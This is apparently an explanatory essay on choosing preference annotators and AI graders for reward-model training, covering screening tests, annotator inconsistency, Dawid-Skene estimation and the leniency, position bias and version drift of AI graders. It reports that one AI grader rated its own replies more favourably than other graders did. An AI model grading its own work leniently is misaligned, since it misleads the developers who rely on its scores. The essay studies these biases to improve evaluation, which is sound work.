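An expert panel can check a HAM-D score against a tape of the interview, but many preference questions have no such check, which is the main objection to using clinical methods to select preference annotators. When a developer tests annotators on how cautious a medical answer should be, the reference answer is whichever one its staff prefer. Annotators with a different view fail the test, and agreement is then higher among those who are left.

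### How a test removes a point of view

Suppose a screening test has 40 pairs of responses. For thirty of them, the right choice depends on facts, and every candidate gets 90% of those right. For the other ten, the choice depends on how cautious a response should be, and the developer's staff prefer the direct response each time. On these, 70% of candidates choose the direct response in nine of the ten pairs, and the other 30% choose the cautious one in nine. The pass mark is 80%.

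About 98% of the candidates who like directness will pass, but only about 2% of those who like caution will. Agreement between two annotators on questions about caution rises from 55% to 81%, even though nobody has become more careful or better informed and only a quarter of the test concerned caution.

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a dataset built partly in this way. Native speakers of several languages judge whether texts are inappropriate because of the values they express. In each set of 50 texts, the researchers include ten that they have already marked as very likely to be inappropriate, and they expect the annotators to agree on more than 95% of these. That check probably does little harm, because the ten are meant to be clear cases. But when two annotators disagree about a text and a third person can't reconcile them, the researchers discard and replace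 the text, so the finished dataset leaves out the texts that divided its annotators most.

Choosing people who agree with experts is common in other subjective work too. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets of argument quality ratings and found that consistency with experts was one of the main criteria for choosing annotators. Only five datasets used annotators chosen to represent a population or to balance characteristics such as gender or politics.

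*The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that high agreement scores require eliminating annotators or labels that diverge from the rest. This is too strong, because clearer instructions can also raise agreement. Some disagreement also isn't worth keeping. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of labelling events in videos, measures disagreement over when an event starts separately from disagreement over what the event is. Differences of a second or two in the start time are mostly arbitrary.

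### How much disagreement is taste?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs. Annotators favoured different responses on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. The table lists the main causes.

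| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. They may be right, but they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length or formatting, so when an annotator carelessly picks the shorter one, it can easily look like a preference for brevity.

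Asking people to judge the same pairs twice is a more direct test. Let D be the share of pairs on which two people disagree, and s the share on which one person contradicts their own earlier choice. If slips are random, the share of pairs on which two people have different settled preferences is:

(D − s) / (1 − 2s)

With D at 28%, as in OpenAI's summary project, and s at 10% (an invented figure), the estimated share of pairs with settled differences is 22.5%, so most of the disagreement would be stable. If people contradicted themselves on 28% of pairs, the estimate would be zero. Settled differences aren't always about taste, though, because two people can also hold different beliefs about a fact and never change them.

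Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller version of this idea in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They separate labelling errors by whether they come from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting habits or passing influences such as tiredness. They also allow each annotator to have their own true answer, and provide a way to check whether a set of labels fits one shared truth or many individual ones better.

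### When annotators have no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers are neither mistakes nor opinions. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds. The examples are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same chatbot response on different occasions.

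| Kind of answer | What it means | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | A reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask a better question |
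| Measurement artifact | The person is confused or not paying attention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

These examples come from PRISM, in which 1,500 people scored responses from many chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

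The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They see this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it follows largely from their method. They called an answer a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it, and few people have strong views about "Hi there!" Someone who scored a greeting 10 and then 100 may also have been careless, which would make the answer an artifact rather than a non-attitude.

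The 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader figures are hard to interpret. The main text reports that 19.9% of 683 closely matched pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, while an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 54.9% of 43,933. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower figure had identical responses, so people may have had good reason to score the other pairs differently.

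For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (a helpful answer would be harmless) to 100 (it would be extremely harmful). They told people to use their own values. Nobody saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar requests and found seven pairs.

The researchers judged three of these pairs to be equivalent. People's ratings of the two requests in these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful, and people rated that request clearly less harmful 7.9% of the time.

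A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the participants may have disagreed. The participants gave the two reactor requests average ratings of 80 and 65, so as a group they saw a difference. Ghafouri and colleagues report an overall inconsistency rate of 35.7% for PluriHarms, but that rate counts every gap of 15 points or more. About 106 of those 240 gaps were in the direction the researchers expected.

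Both datasets also use scores, while most reward models learn from choices between two responses. Someone whose scores on a 100-point scale vary from day to day might still choose the same response of the two every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences.

### What filtering out inconsistent annotators changes

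Ghafouri and colleagues report their most striking results for harm ratings, where they measure inconsistency differently. For each person, they divided the variance of all the ratings on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio counts as consistent.

The more consistent annotators rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent ones. The ratio correlated with a person's average harm rating at −0.65. If the ratio measures reliability, unreliable annotators make dangerous requests look safer than they are.

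But the ratio doesn't show whether people repeat their answers. In an invented example, two people rate five privacy requests that range from innocent to dangerous, and each person's ratings have a variance of 800.

| | Ratings | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees every privacy request as harmful | 85, 90, 90, 90, 95 | 90 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Judges each request separately | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 800 | 1.00 |

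The second person counts as inconsistent even if they would give the same five ratings a month later. The 13-point gap may therefore mean that people who distinguish between requests find fewer of them harmful. A developer who filtered annotators by this ratio could mistake a reasonable view for noise and remove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix's simulated votes by five annotators, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 requests when only the more consistent half could vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent half could. The 18.6% figure probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%. If so, the figure for filtering out inconsistent annotators should be 11.3%.

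Some of those flips would happen by chance. PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline requests, and dropping any half of the annotators can flip a close vote. If the share of people calling a request harmful were spread evenly between 10% and 90% across requests, dropping a random half would flip about 5% of the majorities, or seven or eight requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with dropping a random half.

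They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for inconsistency by background. They also didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. Changing labels doesn't always change a reward model's judgments. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public preference data still gave the rejected response a higher score on 26% of the pairs in that data.

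Comparing annotators with their own earlier answers is useful when there is no right answer, because someone who always prefers cautious answers will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeated items should make up 5% to 8% of each person's work, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. So few repeats would identify only the most erratic annotators. Repeats also can't detect when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, since both may apply their own meaning consistently.

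### Estimating errors without reference answers

Another way to avoid choosing reference answers is to estimate everyone's accuracy from the labels alone. The best-known method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual doctors made mistakes when nobody knew the patient's true condition. Their example used five anaesthetists who had each put the same patients into one of four categories. The method has four steps:

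1. Estimate the right answer for each case, for example by taking the most common one.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these estimates to see how often the rater makes each kind of error.
3. Estimate the right answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing much.

For a choice between two responses, a vote from someone with estimated accuracy a multiplies the odds that the chosen response is right by a / (1 − a). This assumes the person is equally accurate whichever response is right. A vote from a 90% accurate annotator multiplies the odds by 9, and a vote from a 60% accurate one by 1.5. A vote from someone who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged.

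This method makes sense when the questions have right answers. *VGGSounder* (2025) uses it to combine people's judgments about what can be seen or heard in video clips. But *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method assumes each case has one true label, and that once you know that label, knowing one rater's answer doesn't help you predict another's. Raters who share an outlook violate both assumptions.

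Suppose ten annotators compare pairs of responses, one cautious and one direct. Seven choose the direct response 90% of the time, and three choose the cautious one 90% of the time. The majority nearly always favours the direct response, so the method treats it as the right answer. It then estimates an accuracy of 90% for the seven and 10% for the three.

A vote from someone with 10% accuracy multiplies the odds that their chosen response is "right" by 1/9, so the three annotators' votes for caution count as evidence for directness. When the group splits seven to three in the usual way, the odds in favor of the direct response are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, which completely hides a substantial minority view.

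Screening can also hurt results on questions that do have right answers. If half the questions are factual and the three annotators get 90% of those right, their overall accuracy comes out at 50%. The method then ignores their votes on the factual questions too, although they answer those as well as anyone else.

Even in medicine, the method can give overconfident estimates. *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting* re-examined the anaesthetists' data, in which one of the five had rated every patient three times. One patient had four ratings of category 3 and three of category 4, yet Dawid and Skene's estimate gave a 100% probability of category 4. The anaesthetists rarely used that category, so there was little evidence of how accurately any of them used it.

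*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* simulated medical tests that tend to make the same mistakes. Assuming that the tests' errors were independent gave biased estimates of accuracy, but this was still much better than assuming that one imperfect test was always right. On factual questions, then, a developer may do better with Dawid and Skene's method, which also assumes independent errors, than by treating its own staff as infallible.

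Software that searches for mislabelled data has a similar weakness. It often flags labels that are hard for a model to fit, and *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) found that in subjective data these labels are associated with minority opinions.

### Applying a policy or giving an opinion

A good reply to the objection is that a developer may not want annotators' opinions at all. If a company has decided that its chatbot should always mention a drug's serious risks, an annotator who prefers the answer without the warning has misapplied the policy, even if the policy is a bad one. In that case, it is proper to train annotators until they agree. Similarly, a clinical rater who thinks the HAM-D gives too many points to insomnia still has to follow its scoring rules.

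In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation "prescriptive" when annotators apply a policy and "descriptive" when they give their opinions. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked everyone to judge whether each of the same 200 Twitter posts was hateful.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
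|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because the assignment was random, the detailed guidelines almost certainly caused the higher agreement. The short definition made no difference to agreement, and people who had it disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their own opinions. The result shows that people can apply a detailed rule they may not agree with. The experiment tested only one set of guidelines, though, and the higher agreement doesn't show that those guidelines were good.

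If annotators are applying a policy, low agreement therefore means that some of them have misunderstood it or that the policy is unclear, and the developer should find out which. If they are giving opinions, low agreement mostly reflects differences of opinion. Anthropic let its early annotators decide what "helpful" meant, so their 63% agreement with its researchers is weak evidence of the quality of their work.

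Röttger and colleagues warn that many datasets fall between the two, with instructions too vague to define a policy and too few annotators to survey opinion. Missing records add to the problem. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't record which guideline led to each label, so nobody can later tell whether a label came from a rule or a personal view. A developer could ask annotators to name the rule behind each choice and treat choices without one as opinions.

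Outsiders can read a written policy and object to it. But someone has to write it, and it isn't legitimate just because annotators apply it well. A developer could consult the public, though Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about. "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might get different levels of support although they mean nearly the same thing. Asking people about specific cases where honesty has a downside should give more meaningful answers, but it takes longer, and no set of rules will cover every request.

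### Keeping disagreement in the data

A developer that does want opinions has to preserve disagreement during training, and ordinary reward models do this badly. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 scores. The average gap between the two responses' predicted scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response, 1.22 when they were divided, and still 0.86 when most had called the pair a tie.

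Training on every individual label helps a little, because it preserves the difference between a 60–40 split and a unanimous vote. But a single score still can't distinguish a response that divides users from one that everyone finds mediocre. If half of users would give the divisive response +2 and the other half −2, its average is 0, the same as the mediocre one's.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These models were better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The developer has to pay for several labels per pair, and the chatbot still has to respond to divisive requests. It could ask what the user wants, but asking often will annoy people.

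Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) forms the groups from people who tend to agree with each other. Each model then has fewer labels to learn from, and the developer must decide which one to use for a new user.

PluriHarms suggests that demographic groups are a poor guide to how someone will rate harm. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Yet all the measured traits, including psychological ones, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the requests themselves, so these figures understate how much traits matter to disagreement. Even so, two people with the same background may judge a request very differently.

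Li and colleagues had more success with individuals. They gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when given the whole group's average ratings. GPT-5's average error was about the same, at 19.5. Few users will rate 100 requests for a six-point improvement. Adapting to each person's idea of harm is also risky, because someone planning to hurt others may see nothing wrong with a harmful request.

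Representative sampling deals with the separate problem of whose opinions the developer collects. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) includes samples that match the British and American censuses, and it deliberately gave participants no definition of a good response. It takes about 100 people per pair of responses to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share of a population that prefers one of them, so 10,000 pairs would require about a million labels. Röttger and colleagues mention one project that used 641 annotators for 15 examples.

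The developer also has to decide which population matters. For a chatbot that helps moderate harassment of journalists, it might be the general public or the journalists. Even with a perfectly representative sample, the developer has to decide how to handle a 55–45 split, because strong optimisation will push the chatbot towards the majority's choice nearly every time.

### Which tasks justify a reference answer?

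The case for testing annotators against a reference answer depends on the question they are answering.

| Task | Is a reference answer justified? | Suitable checks on annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes, if good sources or qualified experts can settle the question | Share of correct answers |
| Following instructions | Yes, if the request is clear, such as a 100-word limit; no, if it has several reasonable meanings | Share of correct answers on clear requests |
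| Harm | Only for applying a written policy, or for extreme cases | Correct use of the policy; for opinions, repeated pairs |
| Political tone | Only for a specific rule, such as describing both parties' positions; not for whether a response sounds fair | Correct use of the rule; for opinions, repeated pairs and a politically balanced sample |

Extreme cases of harm are useful for catching annotators who aren't reading. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries where people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language was but agreed everywhere that supporting mass murder was very harmful. An annotator who calls support for mass murder harmless is probably not paying attention, but an unusual view of sexually explicit language doesn't justify the same conclusion.

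Many pairs mix these tasks. Two answers to a medical question may differ both in whether the dose is right and in how strongly they urge the user to see a doctor. The developer can ask about the dose and the advice separately and screen annotators only on the dose. If the 40-pair test described earlier dropped its ten questions about caution and kept the 80% pass mark, about 97% of candidates would pass, whichever kind of answer they prefer.

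## Does an AI grader need to be qualified like a human rater?

A developer can give an AI grader written principles or a rubric and have it choose the better response, instead of asking people to choose. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers increasingly use such graders to train models.

An AI grader that labels a whole dataset resembles a central rater who scores every patient in a trial. Using a single rater removes differences between raters, but that rater's bias affects every label. Suppose a worker who supplied 4% of the labels, as in Anthropic's early data, chose the longer response 10 percentage points more often than the others. The overall rate of choosing the longer response would rise by only 0.4 points, but it would rise by 10 if an AI grader with the same habit supplied all the labels.

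### Three comparisons with clinical experts

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four chatbots reply to each. A good reply would point out that something was missing, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty. The same four chatbots then graded all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them or what the AI graders had decided.

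| Who judged the 50 replies | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four graders were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was significantly more lenient than the other. Compared with the clinicians' average of 61%, the graders were 5 to 23 points too lenient. Some test items were also poor. The 50 replies were to 33 different shortened messages, of which 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered properly.

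These graders were lenient towards overconfidence in particular. Equal leniency towards every response would cancel out when two responses are compared, but a grader that doesn't penalize overconfidence has no basis for preferring a more careful reply to an overconfident one.

In *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026), a dietitian and two nutritionists scored 50 AI-written answers to questions about hospital patients' nutrition. Two AI graders scored the same answers, and both groups used a scale from 1 to 5.

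| | Factuality | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between two of the experts | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini and the experts' average | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini's average score minus the experts' | −0.14 | −0.20 | +1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's average score minus the experts' | 0.00 | −0.78 | +0.58 |

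GPT-4o-mini's average safety score was 4.92 out of 5, so it barely separated safe answers from unsafe ones. Two answers described a patient's weight loss although the medical record contained no weight history, and GPT-4o-mini gave both full marks for safety. It compared them with a reference answer, which couldn't show that the record lacked this information. Both graders are small models, and stronger ones may do better. But the experts hardly agreed on safety, with average scores of 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66.

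The third comparison is more favourable to AI graders. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), pairs of specialists studied 300 cases from a South African hospital, agreed on a diagnosis for each and scored one AI model's diagnosis against it. Three AI graders scored the same AI diagnoses against the specialists' diagnosis, and the researchers averaged the three graders' scores. A second human panel rescored 30 cases. Neither the AI graders nor the second panel saw the patients' records.

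| What they scored | Rank correlation with first panel: AI graders | Rank correlation: second human panel | Kappa: AI graders | Kappa: second human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| List of other possible diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The AI graders tracked the first panel more closely than the second on every measure, though some of the kappas are nearly equal. The second panel's results are also imprecise, because with only 30 cases a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.66. Unlike the graders in the other two studies, these were too strict, by about one point on a five-point scale.

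### Why agreement with an average can mislead

An AI grader can agree with a group of experts better than the experts agree with each other and still be no better than any of them. Suppose each expert's score is the sum of a view that all the experts share and an individual error, and that these have equal variances. If the grader's error variance is e times an expert's, its correlation with the average of k experts is:

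1 / √((1 + e)(1 + 1/k))

Two experts correlate with each other at 0.50. A grader with as much error as one expert correlates at 0.61 with the average of three experts, because averaging removes much of the experts' error. Even a grader with twice an expert's error variance correlates with that average at 0.50.

Claude Haiku's kappa for safety was 0.48, compared with 0.16 between two experts, but this is weak evidence that it judges safety better than they do. A fairer test would leave out one expert at a time and check whether that expert or the grader is closer to the average of the other experts.

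Bassett and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect because they compared both the graders and the second panel with the same first panel. But they averaged three graders' scores, which removes some of the graders' random error, so the result doesn't show that a single grader would beat a human panel.

What the grader is compared against can matter even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a grader that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer will match at least one of them.

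### Testing a grader before using it

A developer can test an AI grader far more thoroughly than a trial sponsor can test a person. The grader can score thousands of cases quickly, and it keeps no memory of them between tests.

The first requirement is a set of cases with trusted human scores that the developer keeps out of the grader's prompt and training data. Asking a model whether it has seen a case before isn't a reliable check. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reported recognising research papers that first appeared online months after the model's release.

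*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that correlation with human scores isn't enough to qualify an AI grader. Twelve AI graders scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient grader averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below.

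That gap matters whenever a developer uses a cutoff, such as keeping only responses that score at least 8 out of 10. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed with one harsh grader. Adjusting the grader's scores using 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but the grader then passed 16% that should have failed. Calibration can correct a grader's average severity, but most of its disagreements with human scores on particular essays remain.

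#### Different tasks

A grader may qualify for one kind of judgment and fail at another, as with factuality and safety in the nutrition study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examines chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three AI graders agreed with the human consensus at an overall kappa of 0.74, but the kappa was 0.97 on one criterion, "No Referral", and only 0.34 on another, "Embellishes".

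The developer should also check whether a grader favours models from its own company. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 judged 86% of its own replies appropriate, while the other three graders averaged 70% for the same replies. Some of the difference came from GPT-5.5's general leniency, and after Afrasyab adjusted for that, an 11-point gap remained, which was not significant on its own. Fatyanosa and colleagues found no clear self-preference in GPT-4o-mini, though they had few models from its company to test.

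#### Repeated runs

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 AI graders each scored the same responses ten times, with some randomness in their output. The most consistent graders gave their own most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%.

Their scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave both responses in a pair the same score about 42% of the time. Developers can break many of these ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a 70% chance to a 4 and a 30% chance to a 5, the developer records 4.3. This also makes the score repeatable.

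Repeatability is easy to achieve but doesn't make an AI grader accurate. Sunkavalli's graders needed only one or two runs to give repeatable scores. But a second trained human rater was available for comparison on four sets of English essays, and the best AI grader came closer than that rater to the human scores on only one of them.

#### Swapped positions

Li and colleagues showed AI graders each pair of responses twice, reversing the order the second time. With a simple prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B chose the same response both times in only 50% of pairs, and Gemma-2-9B in 73%.

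When an AI grader's verdict depends on the order of the two responses, shuffling them makes the label random. If half of the labels are random, a quarter of all labels will be wrong even if the rest are perfect, and the developer will need about four times as many labels. It is cheaper to run each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

#### The spread of human opinion

A grader that only picks a winner hides how divided people are, so Li and colleagues trained graders to predict the share who prefer each response. The grader gives a probability p that a person will prefer response B, and earns a reward of:

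1 − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, the average reward is highest when p is 0.7. The method therefore works with only one label per pair, as long as there are many pairs.

Training cut Gemma's typical error from about 35 percentage points to 28, and it chose the same response regardless of order 89% of the time. That error is still large, although some of it comes from estimating each "true" share from ten labels. Those labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so the experiment doesn't show that the grader can predict the spread of real people's opinions. On a separate set of about 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three people, the grader matched the majority 73% of the time.

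A developer can test whether an AI grader's confidence tracks human agreement by collecting many human labels on each of a few hundred pairs. A qualified grader should assign a high probability to the preferred response where people agree and near-even probabilities where they don't.

### Do panels of AI graders help?

Averaging several raters helps less when they make the same mistakes, as AI graders tend to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

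If the graders' errors have an average correlation of φ, a panel of k graders is worth about this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The graders' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine graders provided about as much information as 2.2 graders with independent errors. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single grader was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine graders with independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time.

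On two other datasets, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But Kohli identified the best grader after seeing the answers, and it wasn't always the same model. A developer with no human labels wouldn't know which to choose, so a panel still gives some protection against picking a bad one.

Agreement among graders doesn't prove they are accurate either. All four of Afrasyab's graders approved 31 of the 50 replies, but one clinician rejected eight of those 31 and the other rejected five.

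### A new version is a new rater

The practice of letting raters with a good record skip training makes little sense for an AI grader whose model has changed, even if the new version has almost the same name. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, the share of research papers that AI reviewers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers, so a repeatability check would not have revealed the shift.

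Newer versions of a model can grade more harshly or more leniently than older ones. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that three of the newer ones gave lower scores and two gave higher ones. The shifts ranged from 19 to 133 points out of 1,000.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate three problems that call for different responses.

| What changes | How to detect it | What to do |
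|---|---|---|
| All scores move up or down | The average changes but the order stays the same | Recalibrate |
| Some cases change places | The order changes more than it does between runs of one version | Score the old cases again with the new grader |
| The grader stops telling cases apart | Most cases get the same score | Don't use the new grader for this task |

A uniform shift cancels out when one grader compares two responses, but the other two problems affect preference labels. Zhang and Yang found an extreme case when they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, which gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not have noticed. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the problem, and the model could still tell good code from bad.

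A new prompt therefore needs a new test too. Anchor items work well for this because the developer can give the same cases to the old and new graders. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the fifth, the 19-point shift, took about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang recommend auditing about 200 scores.

Anchor items also help when a chatbot's average score suddenly falls, since either the chatbot or the grader may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a method for telling which one changed, partly by giving the same grader a stricter prompt. A developer should record the model version, prompt and settings used to produce every label. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a grader's reliability also includes how the software handles verdicts it can't read.

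### Who checks the experts?

A test's accuracy depends on its reference answers. If the experts who wrote them got 10% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, a perfect grader will score 90%, and one that makes the same mistakes as the experts will score 100%.

This is a realistic error rate. The experts in the nutrition study marked three of the 50 reference answers as wrong or open to dispute, and criticised two more in their comments. One answer gave nutrient percentages that didn't add up to 100. Two of the three experts had helped write the reference answers, so outsiders might have found more problems.

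Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists to review 20 cases in which the AI models disagreed most with the expert panels. They report that the specialists favoured the models' diagnoses over the panels'. But expert mistakes are most likely to turn up in cases of extreme disagreement, so these 20 are weak evidence of how often the panels were wrong overall. The specialists also saw both diagnoses before deciding, and a well-argued AI diagnosis may have swayed them.

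Reviewing only disagreements also misses any mistake that the experts and the grader share. New experts should therefore check a random sample of all the reference answers, giving their own answers before seeing anyone else's.
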